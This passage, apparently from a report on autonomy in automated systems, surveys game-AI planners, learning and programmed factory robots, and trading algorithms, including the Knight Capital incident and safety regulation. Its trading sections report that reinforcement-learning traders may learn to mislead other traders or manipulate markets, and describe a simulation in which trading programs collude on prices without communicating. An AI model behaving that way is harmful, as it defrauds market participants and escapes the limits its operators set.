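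Despite these cases, planners are increasingly replacing state machines and behaviour trees in games, according to the textbook section *Social Impact*. It lists *Tomb Raider* (2013) and *Middle-earth: Shadow of Mordor* (2014) among the games that followed *F.E.A.R.*, and dates the first commercial game with a task network to 2009. That game was *Killzone 2*, by the Dutch studio Guerrilla. Guerrilla's *HTN Planning in Decima* says that a task network still drives characters' high-level decisions in the studio's game engine.

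### Ubisoft moves from scripts to a planner

Ubisoft Quebec gave characters more freedom to choose their steps in *Assassin's Creed Odyssey*, a game about sneaking and fighting in ancient Greece, and *Immortals Fenyx Rising*, a lighter game about Greek myths. Girard (2021), a programmer at the studio, describes in detail how this went in *Postmortem*.

After *Assassin's Creed Syndicate* (2015), the studio's characters ran on a few enormous state machines. Programmers had added features to these for years, sometimes with hasty fixes before a deadline. New behaviours often had side effects elsewhere, and the team was spending more and more time on unusual cases. The studio chose goal-oriented action planning so that designers could write the rules and characters could plan their own actions within them. Designers would no longer have total control, but Girard's team thought they wouldn't need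 it.

The biggest gain was modularity. The programmers turned pieces of the old state machines, such as searching a haystack, into separate actions, so they could give an action to one kind of enemy without affecting the others. Girard writes that this alone would have made the change worthwhile, and that debugging became dramatically easier.

The easier debugging depended on new tools. A planner's code is short and general, so a programmer learns very little about why an enemy did something by following the code line by line. The studio therefore logged every option the planner tried, along with its cost and the conditions it still had to meet. The team found it spent more time asking why something hadn't happened than why something had. For *Immortals*, it added explanations of why the planner had left out certain actions.

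Scripts don't always give designers more control than planners do. Ubisoft's old state machines specified every step, but they had grown so tangled that people struggled to predict what a change would do. With the planner, they had less control over individual moves but understood the whole system better.

The planner also solved a long-standing problem for the studio. Its games often failed to determine whether an enemy could reach the player, who could climb or fly to places enemies couldn't. The rule in the older games was that a human-sized enemy could reach a player within 1.3 metres of the edge of the walkable area, which failed badly for a cyclops. In *Immortals*, designers entered the reach of each attack, and the planner compared combinations of movements and attacks.

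Ubisoft limited the planner in several ways to save computing time. It divided the actions among three states (investigation, search and fight) and gave the planner only the actions for the character's current state. In *Odyssey*, the program also picked the nearest suitable object before planning began. An enemy that had to pick something up and use it elsewhere might therefore walk to the nearest object behind it and then double back, even if another object lay on its way. *Immortals* let the planner compare up to three objects, so a monster could consider the throw when choosing a boulder.

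The studio also tried to use the planner for *Odyssey*'s ships. Ships never stop moving and can't turn on the spot, so each one needed two planners, one for movement and one for attacks. Girard concluded that a separate system for ships would have been better.

### The best move for the enemy and the best move for the player

Girard's team began by assuming that a character should choose the best behaviour for its situation. Their first test was a guard who liked starting fires and chose what to burn according to distance. But the assumption caused problems once the planner had to run real fights. If one sword swing is always the best option, an enemy will use it every time. However clever the calculation, the enemy looks broken or stupid to the player. Girard writes that the AI's game is "not the same as what the players are playing".

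In the soldier example, the planner searches for the most efficient way to kill the player, but the player wants a varied fight that makes some sense and leaves time to react. A chess program doesn't have this problem, because its users usually want it to find the strongest move.

The *Odyssey* team noticed this with little time left to fix it, so they added a random amount to the cost of each action. This worked well enough for release because the planner calculated each cost only once, before searching. When the studio improved the planner for *Immortals*, the random costs stopped making sense.

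To see why, suppose an enemy can reach the player by a short path costing 2 or a long path costing 3, and then swing a sword. The swing costs 3 plus a random amount between 0 and 2, which the planner draws once. If it draws 1, the two plans cost 6 and 7, so the planner picks the short path. It would pick the short path whatever the draw, because the swing adds the same cost to both plans. The random amount can still affect whether the enemy swings a sword or uses some other attack.

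For *Immortals*, the planner recalculated costs at every step of its search. This made sense, because an enemy that plans to walk somewhere will be at a different distance from everything when it arrives. But the planner also drew a new random amount each time. It might draw 1.8 for the swing after the short path and 0.2 for the swing after the long one. The plans would then cost 6.8 and 6.2, and the enemy would take the long way round for no reason. Girard says players wouldn't necessarily have noticed, but the same action no longer had a consistent cost.

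The studio almost entirely replaced the random amounts with a cost that depended on when the character had last used the action. This makes the planner less likely to choose a recently used swing, while keeping that swing's cost the same within a comparison. Girard reports that the new method gave much better variety. Designers also ended almost every plan with an action that recorded pacing information.

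Monolith had dealt with the same gap partly through dialogue. Orkin saw no point in coordinating a squad if players couldn't tell, so soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* talk to each other about what they are doing. When only one soldier is left, he may say he needs reinforcements. Monolith never programmed reinforcements, but players soon met more soldiers and assumed he had called them. The game's apparent flanking attacks were mostly accidental. A soldier whose cover was no longer safe would go to the nearest safe cover he knew of, and if a wall was in the way, his route around it might bring him out on the player's flank.

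A good move isn't always an enjoyable one, which is a reason not to use a planner whose costs measure only success. It is a weaker argument against planners in general, because designers can include variety and pacing in the costs, as Ubisoft did. The disagreement is about whether people can express what they want as numbers. Isla's experience with twenty competing behaviours suggests that they often can't, while Ubisoft's suggests that they can do it fairly well with good logs and a second game to correct the mistakes of the first.

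### Computing cost as an explanation

Studios might have avoided planners simply because they were too slow. A game typically gives this kind of work less than a tenth of the time between frames, or about 1.67 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. In the worst case, the planning time of *F.E.A.R.*'s method grows exponentially with the number of actions and the length of the plan. According to Prévost, Cardon and colleagues, in *Topological Planning with Post-unique and Unary Actions* (2023), this limits a game to planning for about a dozen characters between frames.

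Prévost and colleagues found a much faster method for plans like those in shooting games. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of actions plus the number of dependencies between them:

$$O(|A| + |E_A|)$$

In their test, an ordinary desktop processor produced more than three million plans of up to ten actions in under 1.67 milliseconds. That is about 16 processor cycles per plan even with all eight cores busy, so the conditions must have been very favourable. But a game could manage with a tiny fraction of that speed.

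The method requires that each action change only one thing, that no two available actions have the same effect, and that no action appear twice in a plan. Further conditions on how the actions depend on each other guarantee that none repeats. The rule about effects matters most for control. Shooting and punching both leave the player dead, so the planner couldn't have both. Some other part of the game would have to rule one out first, as *F.E.A.R.* often did by checking whether each action suited the situation. The planner would then have no alternative attacks to compare, so changing the cost assigned to loading a gun would make no difference.

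The 2023 result shows that processing time was not an unavoidable obstacle to the simple plans that shooters mostly used, though it doesn't show that a planner with many competing options is fast. Even the older method was fast enough for simple plans. Jacopin called its speed in *F.E.A.R.* perfect, and cited a report that the planner in *Fall of Cybertron* was the fastest part of that game's AI.

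Task networks aren't always faster than ordinary planners. Černý and Gemrot (2013) found that they did worse in a puzzle-like game, with no clear winner in combat. They also have trouble when the situation changes quickly. Namiki, Mori and colleagues (2021), at the Japanese publisher Square Enix, identified making new plans as the basic problem for task networks in fast games. In *Game Applications of HTN Planning with State Variables*, Nau (2013) writes that one reason for the limited use of planners is that they traditionally store facts in a form that ordinary game code doesn't use.

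In Ubisoft's case, the record lets us separate limits on computing from design needs. The three states and the early choice of objects saved computing time, and the studio loosened the limit on objects once it knew where the real bottlenecks were. The changes for variety and pacing had nothing to do with speed, since the enemy would have chosen the same sword swing on a faster computer.

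## Factory robots that learn and factory robots that are programmed

A factory manager wants a robot to move the same way every time, because the next machine on the line needs each part in the same place at the same point in each cycle. That kind of repetition would make an enemy in a game look broken if it swung its sword the same way every time.

### How a programmed arm does its job

Suppose a robot arm has to load metal brackets into a press from a fixture, which holds every bracket in the same position. The programmer teaches the arm a series of positions from the fixture to the press. For each move between positions, she chooses a type of motion, usually a fast swing through open space and a slow straight line for the last few centimetres.

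She also adds interlocks, which are conditions that hold one machine back until another is ready. The arm waits outside the press until a signal shows the press is open, and the press can't close until the arm has left. An interlock on the gate of the surrounding fence stops the arm if somebody walks in.

An arm that works like this has to be repeatable, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. Repeatability is how closely the arm returns to a position it has visited before, and accuracy is how closely it reaches a position given as coordinates. Suppose an arm always stops 1 millimetre to the left of where its controller calculates, give or take 0.05 millimetres. The programmer taught the grasp with the arm at the fixture, so the stored position already allows for the 1 millimetre, and the arm returns to within 0.05 millimetres of it. If a camera finds the bracket instead and the controller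 calculates where to go, the grasp is off by the full millimetre, along with any error in the camera's estimate.

A fixed path also takes the same time on every cycle. If the line delivers a bracket every 30 seconds, an arm that always takes 28 seconds keeps up, but one that averages 25 and sometimes needs 45 to find its grip will delay everything behind it unless the factory adds space for brackets to queue. A fixed path is easier to make safe, too, because an engineer can watch the whole cycle, see where the arm could trap a hand, and fence off that area.

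The drawback of programmed robots is the cost of preparation. A factory that makes 100,000 identical brackets can pay for a fixture and several days of programming, but a workshop that changes products every week often can't.

### Baxter and Sawyer

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who had co-founded iRobot, started Rethink Robotics with Ann Whitaker in 2008 to build robots that needed much less preparation. Its first product, Baxter, came out in 2012. It had two arms and an animated face on a screen, and it could work next to people without a fence. GE, an investor, said Rethink's robots could adapt to the variability and imperfections of the real world.

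According to Robohub's *Rethink Robotics closes its doors* (2018), a worker could show Baxter an object to store in its memory and teach it a task by moving its arms. Factories teach ordinary arms in a similar way, but Baxter could store what to pick up as well as where to go. It was then supposed to find the object with its cameras, and to detect when it had dropped a part and fetch another.

Baxter was therefore only modestly autonomous. Like the characters in *Oblivion*, it followed a routine but filled in some of the details itself. A person set the goal and demonstrated the steps, and the robot located the object and recovered from a few kinds of mistake.

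To make Baxter safe around people, Rethink put springs in its joints. In most robot arms, a motor drives a gearbox and the gearbox turns the joint. In Baxter's series elastic actuators, the gearbox pushed on a spring and the spring turned the joint, so the arm gave way a little if it hit somebody. It also gave way under its own load. For a single joint, the tip of the arm sags by about

$$d = L\,\frac{\tau}{k}$$

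where *L* is the length of the arm, τ is the turning force on the joint and *k* is the stiffness of the spring. Suppose a horizontal arm 1 metre long holds 2 kilograms at its tip, and the stiffness is 1,000 newton-metres per radian. The turning force from the load is about 20 newton-metres, so the tip drops by 2 centimetres.

A controller can measure the bend in the spring and correct for it while the arm is still. But an arm on springs also sways when it stops, so the controller has to move it more slowly or wait for the swaying to stop, both of which lengthen the cycle. Ilian Bonev, a robotics professor and co-founder of the robot maker Mecademic, said in *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown* (Crowe, 2018) that Rethink had probably spent too much effort trying to fix hardware problems with software.

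The one-armed Sawyer followed in 2015. It was smaller and lighter than Baxter but could carry more, and it had better motion control and machine vision. It kept Baxter's springs. Rethink's later software for Sawyer also displayed a task as a behaviour tree, the structure Bungie used for enemies in *Halo 2*, so an engineer could inspect and edit the steps the robot had learned from a demonstration. This gave customers more explicit control over the robot while keeping training by demonstration.

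### Why Rethink closed

Rethink shut down on 3 October 2018, after raising $149.5 million. Its chief executive, Scott Eckert, said that sales had fallen short and that a deal to sell the company had collapsed at the last minute. Design Development Today's *Rethink Robotics Closes its Doors Amid Sluggish Sales* quotes him as saying that Rethink had come out "a little early" with a very innovative product.

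The product was probably not too early for the market, because a rival was selling robot arms to the same kind of customer. Universal Robots, a Danish company, made stiffer arms that could also work near people but mostly ran programs with fixed positions. It had sold more than 8,000 arms by the end of 2015. Rethink had passed 1,000 robots that September, with a good portion going to universities. Numatic Engineering, a Californian firm that installs robots in factories, sold no Rethink robots in its first 12 months as a distributor. It later began selling Universal Robots' arms and sold one in the first week and 18 in the first year.

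Crowe interviewed a dozen of Rethink's former distributors and installers. All of them said the springs were a major reason the robots were imprecise. Steve Leach, Numatic's president, said customers lost interest after watching a demonstration because Baxter wasn't accurate or smooth. The springs also made the arms noisy, which made people think the mechanism was poor. These distributors had lost money or time on Rethink, which may have made them harsher, but they had also been with customers who decided against the robots.

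Price explains much less of why customers switched to Universal Robots, whose arms had more limited perception than Baxter and Sawyer. Baxter cost about $22,000 at its launch and Sawyer about $29,000, while Universal Robots charged more than $30,000 for its mid-sized arm.

None of the distributors complained that Baxter made bad decisions or that customers wanted more control over it. The closest complaint came from a former partner, who said Rethink presented Sawyer's features as finished when they worked only in a very narrow range of applications. Bruce Welty, the founder of Locus Robotics, called Baxter "a roboticist's robot, not a tool for a job". Universities didn't need Baxter to load a press every 30 seconds, and they were delighted with it. Ruzena Bajcsy at Berkeley used the robots every week in a course with 150 students.

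Precision and autonomy were partly linked. An arm that finds its own target needs to be accurate, while one that replays taught positions can work with poor accuracy. Springs would have slowed any robot's cycle time, and they were especially unsuitable for a robot that was supposed to locate objects itself. A stiff Baxter with the same cameras and training method would have been a much fairer test of whether factories wanted a robot that adapts, but Rethink never sold one.

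Rethink ran out of money without switching to a less autonomous design, so its closure doesn't count as a retreat. Numatic did switch, but as a distributor choosing between two suppliers. Some of Rethink's builders also moved to Universal Robots, which hired more than 20 former Rethink employees within weeks, according to Vision Systems Design's *Universal Robots adds 20-plus former Rethink Robotics employees to its staff* (2018).

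### Tesla's and Boeing's robots

Six months before Rethink closed, Elon Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated. Tesla was struggling to build the Model 3, its first mass-market car. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the company made 260 of them in the third quarter of 2017 and had reached 2,020 in a week by the end of March 2018, against a weekly target of 2,500. Musk said Tesla had removed a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts" that wasn't working. He also blamed the decision to put too much new technology into the car at once.

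Tesla had expected robots to do final assembly too, and to lower its costs. Gardner Web's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation* cites analysts at Bernstein who called automated final assembly a fallacy and pointed out that General Motors and Volkswagen had tried it and failed. The analysts recommended getting a process stable before automating it, because otherwise "you get automated errors". The warning applies to programmed robots because a machine that repeats a fixed motion also repeats any mistake in it.

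Boeing had similar trouble with its 777 airliner. It installed pairs of robots, one inside the fuselage and one outside, to drill holes and fasten the metal panels together. The Seattle Times reported in November 2019 that Boeing was giving up the system after struggling for years to keep the robots coordinated. Mechanics went back to installing the fasteners by hand, helped by simpler drilling machines that run along tracks on the fuselage.

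There is no good evidence that Tesla's conveyors or Boeing's drilling robots chose their own steps, though these stories are often told as defeats for intelligent machines because both companies built something ambitious, abandoned it and explained why. By the five questions about autonomy, replacing the machines with people arguably increased autonomy. A mechanic who notices that two panels don't quite line up can decide what to do about it, which a robot following a list of drilling positions can't. The companies replaced scripted systems with people partly because people adapt, so they might have kept a learned robot that adapted as well as people do.

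### Safety rules for behaviour that nobody wrote

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and another covers the finished installation, including the gripper, whatever it is carrying and the people nearby. The revision added limits, previously in a separate document, on how hard a robot may press on or strike a person. It also treats working alongside people as a property of the installation rather than the arm, since an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife.

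The standard's reliability requirements apply to safety functions, such as the emergency stop and the speed limit. A common requirement, performance level d, means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Engineers can calculate this rate for a stop circuit with two separate channels from the failure rates of its components. A neural network's mistakes depend on the camera images it receives, so engineers have no table of failure rates to use.

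Testing alone would take a long time. If a system runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, and failures are equally likely at any time, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*T* per hour. To show that the rate is below one in a million per hour, *T* has to be 3 million hours, or about 340 years for one robot. A fleet of 1,000 running day and night could log those hours in about four months. But if the manufacturer then retrains the network, the earlier hours are only weak evidence about the new version.

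Builders can avoid the problem by keeping the network out of the safety functions. A learned policy moves the arm, while an ordinary scanner and safety controller stop it if somebody comes too close. Google DeepMind does not offer its robot models as a substitute for this equipment. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the models can detect people entering the work area and should then stop, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

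European law makes this division of labour more attractive. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text). Manufacturers can assess many kinds of machine themselves, but an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, as well as machines with such safety systems built in. A learned vision system that decides when a robot must stop for a person therefore needs outside assessment. This rule doesn't cover a learned policy that only picks up brackets while a conventional scanner does the stopping.

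The regulation also covers control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. They must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. A product that keeps learning after its sale clearly counts as self-evolving, but it is less clear whether a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze does. Either way, a manufacturer can use a learned policy, but it has good reason to freeze the policy, confine it to one task and leave safety to a simpler system.

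### What a 96% success rate means on a production line

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a vision-language-action model, the kind of network that performed poorly in LIBERO-PRO when objects were moved. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced it on 10 November 2026 as Google DeepMind's most capable model of this kind. The company has also tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots sorted parts (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026).

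The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each one in the right container. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. They succeeded 96% of the time. A robot that only repeats taught positions can't do this task, because the brackets lie differently in the bin each time.

Google DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that the company did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the task took or how fast the line ran. The number of attempts greatly affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robots succeeded in 24 out of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. If they succeeded in 960 out of 1,000, it is probably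 between 95% and 97%.

Suppose the rate is exactly 96% for each part, and the line handles 1,000 parts in an eight-hour shift. The robot then fails on 40 parts, or one every 12 minutes. The cost depends on what happens next:

- If the robot drops a bracket, notices and tries again, it loses a few seconds.
- If a person has to come over and spend a minute putting things right, the failures take up 40 minutes of somebody's shift.
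- If the robot puts the wrong bracket in a container and nobody notices, a worker further along may have to stop the line, or the wrong part may end up in a car.

The published figure doesn't show which of these make up the 4%, or whether a success means one bracket or a whole set. If the 96% is per bracket, about a third of ten-bracket sets would contain a mistake. To fail on only one part per shift, the robot would need a success rate of 99.9%, which means cutting its failures to a fortieth of the present number.

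The factory might not need to wait for that. If every failure is obvious and takes a minute to fix, one person could look after several robots, and the robots might pay for themselves at 96%. A programmed arm can also fail when a part arrives out of place. A fair comparison would count the full cost of the alternative, including the fixtures or the worker who now sorts the brackets.

The model is improving fast. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, its success rate rose from the earlier model's 0% to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with failing at sweeping almost half the time. Kanishka Rao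 of Google DeepMind was more cautious about the previous model in July, calling true dexterity a distant goal in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

### Amazon halts Blue Jay

Amazon dropped Blue Jay, a warehouse robot that learns, within months of introducing it in October 2025. The robot had several arms hanging from the ceiling and sorted and moved packages for same-day delivery. heise online's *Amazon takes packing robot Blue Jay out of service* quotes Amazon calling it "a technology that learns from interactions". According to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*, Amazon tested it at a site in South Carolina and said advances in AI had allowed it to develop the robot in only about a year.

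Amazon stopped the Blue Jay project in January 2026 and moved the team to other work. TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026) attributes the decision to cost and to difficulties with manufacturing and installation. A heavy machine hung from a ceiling is expensive to install and hard to move. Blue Jay could also handle only about 75% of item types, so people or other machines would still have had to handle the rest.

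Amazon's cancellation of Blue Jay meets more of the criteria for a retreat from autonomy than the Tesla or Boeing cases do, because Blue Jay relied on learned perception and Amazon could have afforded to continue. Jacobs reports in *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut* that Amazon turned to another system, Orbital, and said it would reuse Blue Jay's core technology in other projects. The case still falls short, because there is no sign that Orbital decides less for itself, and none of the stated reasons for the cancellation concerns Blue Jay's decisions. Amazon seems to have rejected the ceiling mounting and kept much of the software.

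Other companies are adopting learning robots in stages. Volvo has begun training humanoid robots made by Hexagon at its Belgian factory and wants them working in production by mid-2027, according to *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes* (Guyot, 2026). GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, plans to take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years and pay for them as a service. The plan depends on successful trials, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

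## Trading algorithms that learn inside fixed limits

Brokers use programs to carry out large orders for pension funds and other investors, and some of those programs learn. Suppose a fund wants to sell a million shares in a company, and about five million trade on a normal day. If the broker sells them all at once, it will run out of buyers at the current price and have to accept lower and lower offers. But if it spreads the sale over several weeks, the price may fall for an unrelated reason before it finishes.

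Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, derived a schedule that balances these two costs. The number of shares still unsold at time *t* is

$$x(t) = X\,\frac{\sinh(\kappa(T-t))}{\sinh(\kappa T)}$$

Here *X* is the number of shares at the start, *T* is the deadline, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, sinh(*z*) = (e^*z* − e^−*z*)/2. The number κ determines how much of the selling happens early. When the broker trades at short intervals, it is roughly

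$$\kappa \approx \sqrt{\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{\eta}}$$

where σ is the volatility of the price, η is how much the price drops when the broker sells faster, and λ is how much the client dislikes uncertainty. A nervous client or a volatile share makes κ larger, so the broker sells more at the beginning. If fast selling is expensive, κ is smaller and the broker spreads the sale out.

In Almgren and Chriss's test case, a broker has five days to sell a million shares priced at $50, and κ is about 0.6 per day. The formula gives this schedule:

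| Day | Shares sold | Shares left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 454,000 | 546,000 |
| 2 | 252,000 | 294,000 |
| 3 | 143,000 | 151,000 |
| 4 | 87,000 | 64,000 |
| 5 | 64,000 | 0 |

With the other numbers in the test case, the sale costs about $905,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $610,000. Selling 200,000 shares every day would cost about $660,000 on average, but with a standard deviation of $1.04 million. Selling everything on the first day would remove almost all the uncertainty but cost about $2.56 million.

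The schedule is a script, because the broker can calculate all of it before the first trade. Almgren and Chriss proved that in their model, the broker gains nothing by watching the market and adapting. They assumed that each price movement is independent of earlier ones, so Monday's movement does not help predict Tuesday's. If the broker recalculated the best plan on Tuesday evening, it would get the remaining three days of the original plan.

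Real prices are slightly predictable, but Almgren and Chriss found that this matters little for a large order. With the trading costs in their test case, even a strong correlation of 0.5 between consecutive ten-minute price movements was worth only about $257 a day, and the gain is the same for an order of any size. News matters more. If a company is due to announce its earnings on Wednesday, the best plan is to follow one trading schedule until then and choose another when the result is known.

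### What J.P. Morgan let its programs learn

A learning program can find patterns that the fixed schedule does not use. *Optimal execution in a fractional setting with reinforcement learning* (2026) trained a selling policy for a model market in which past price movements could help forecast later ones. The policy beat the Almgren–Chriss schedule whenever past movements were informative and matched it otherwise.

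Banks had a more practical reason to try learning. In *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading*, Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues (2018) write that the trading programs their team at J.P. Morgan wanted to improve on often had tens of thousands of lines of hand-written code, with layers of special cases that made them hard to change. Ubisoft had the same trouble with its state machines.

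Much of the complexity is in carrying out the schedule. The broker may know that it should sell 454,000 shares on Monday, but it still has to choose the size, price and timing of each order. It can accept the best price a buyer is offering, or ask for slightly more and wait for a buyer who may never come. It can also do both at once by placing several orders at different prices.

A program that reconsiders its orders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, whereas a game of Go takes about 200 moves. If the program can place three orders at a time, each with ten possible prices and ten possible sizes, it chooses from a million combinations each time.

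J.P. Morgan used reinforcement learning for this lower level. Quantitative models and the client's preferences determined roughly how fast to trade, and a learned policy placed the orders. The bank restricted the policy to a bounded set of actions. It trained separate policies for orders that trade immediately and orders that wait, then trained longer-term policies to combine them. The team used its knowledge of trading to write rules for some of this coordination. By 2018, the bank was running the second generation of the system.

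Regulation was one reason for these limits. In some regions, trading programs had to behave predictably, and the bank had to be able to explain how a program's actions gave the client the best possible result. Separate layers made it easier for the team to see which part had made a decision and why. A more complicated program might also have been too slow to use.

The team also had to add rules that a program can't learn from its profits. Its training counts losing trades as bad and profitable ones as good, even when the profit comes from misleading other traders, so people have to forbid that explicitly.

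Ordinary reinforcement learning also aims for the best average result, which may not be what the client wants. Suppose one way of placing an order always costs 5 cents a share, and another costs 2 cents nine times out of ten and 30 cents the tenth time. The second is cheaper on average, at 4.8 cents, but a cautious client would probably prefer the first. Bacoyannis and colleagues therefore proposed ranking actions by their certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed result that the client would find just as good:

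$$CE = U^{-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[U(r)]\bigr)$$

Here *r* is the uncertain result, 𝔼 is the average over possible results, and *U* measures how much the client values each result. If the client's dislike of a cost grows with its square, the risky method is as bad as a guaranteed cost of about 9.7 cents, so the program should choose the steady method. The program still picks the orders, but people have specified more of the goal.

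Training was also difficult because markets are very hard to simulate. *Consistent time travel for realistic interactions with historical data* (2024) points out that a video game, by contrast, gives a learning program a perfect simulator. A record of last Tuesday's trades shows what happened without the program's orders. If the program had offered 50,000 more shares, other traders would have reacted, changing the rest of the record. J.P. Morgan trained its programs in simulated markets that reproduced only some properties of real ones, which is a good reason not to trust a policy with actions far outside what the simulator handles well.

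J.P. Morgan gave its program more autonomy than the hand-written code had, and kept limits around the part that learned. This was not a retreat from a more autonomous system. There is no sign that the first generation had more freedom than the second, or that the bank ever let a learned policy decide which shares a client should own.

### Learned forecasts and hand-written actions

Many trading firms use machine learning more cautiously than J.P. Morgan did. In 2022, the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, examined firms that trade very rapidly with their own money. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* found that 80% to 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures used machine learning, but none used reinforcement learning.

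The models predicted prices, often a second or less ahead, from hundreds or thousands of measurements of recent orders and trades. People wrote the rules for what to do with each prediction. For example, the program might send a buy order if the model predicted that the price would be higher in one second. The program could send, change or cancel orders, but it couldn't invent a new way to trade.

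These programs trade without waiting for approval, and their behaviour can change because the firms update the models regularly. In terms of the five questions about autonomy, the programs have permission to act and do some learning, but people still choose the steps. Several firms expected to use reinforcement learning eventually. The AFM thought a reinforcement learning program would probably learn to manipulate the market if its only goal was to maximise profit.

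AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* is based on evidence from only four large firms, which the AFM warned may not be typical. A later survey of 323 institutions, AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), found that 53% used AI or intended to within a year. Firms trading with their own money used AI to forecast prices and optimise their strategies. The survey doesn't establish whether any of them had moved to reinforcement learning.

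*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 55% of AI uses at 118 firms involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures are weak evidence about trading, because the survey covered the whole financial industry, including uses such as fraud detection and customer support. The largest group, about 22% of all uses, was in operations and IT.

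### Knight Capital's old code

A program can do enormous damage without learning anything. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of a scripted system and bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, explains how it happened.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

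In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete. But a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the signal activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer received the count that would have stopped it. From 212 customer orders, the router produced about four million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

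Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior staff later saw the positions growing on a monitor, but the monitor couldn't stop the orders. While trying to fix the problem, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

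Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed $2 million in about one second, so an automatic block would have made this a minor incident.

The case supports limiting how much a program can trade, and how fast, before something stops it. Human supervision was of little use at 1,500 trades a second, because the router made thousands more errors before anyone could understand one. The case is poor evidence that scripts are safer than learned policies, since people wrote every step the router followed.

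### Limits that don't depend on how the program works

The United States already required such limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010, and the rule applied to Knight from July 2011. It requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. Each broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

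This kind of check can be very simple. Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and the router has already bought 900. If the router sends an order for another 300, a separate program can reject it because the total would be 1,200. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it.

The European Union's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, known as RTS 6, require limits on orders before they reach the market and a kill function that lets a firm cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Firms must also review their trading systems and controls every year. As the AFM explains, exchanges must be able to suspend or restrict trading when prices move unexpectedly.

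In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, issued guidance for national regulators that covers these controls and touches on AI (ESMA, 2026). The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

A check on order size, like a robot's safety controller, works the same way whether a person or a neural network chose the order, so a firm can let a program learn without first proving that everything it learns is sensible. The limits also apply to scripts like Knight's, which its engineers had good reason to think they understood.

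Trading firms told the AFM they were not very worried about being unable to explain their models, because they thought a program should be judged by the orders it sends. The AFM disagreed in part, because if a program seems to have disrupted the market, a regulator needs to know why it acted as it did to tell whether it was trading legitimately.

### Programs that learn to cooperate

Limits on individual orders are much less effective against collusion, where competing traders keep prices favourable to themselves by trading less aggressively. People who collude usually have to agree on a plan, but learning programs may not need to. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Financial Times reporting, describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which AI programs traded with each other. The programs could gradually arrive at manipulated prices without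 communicating, just by responding to one another's trades.

Suppose two programs find the same underpriced share every day. Each can buy gently, which keeps the price low, or aggressively, which pushes it up. If both buy gently, each makes $10. If both buy aggressively, each makes $6. If only one buys aggressively, it makes $15 and the other makes $2.

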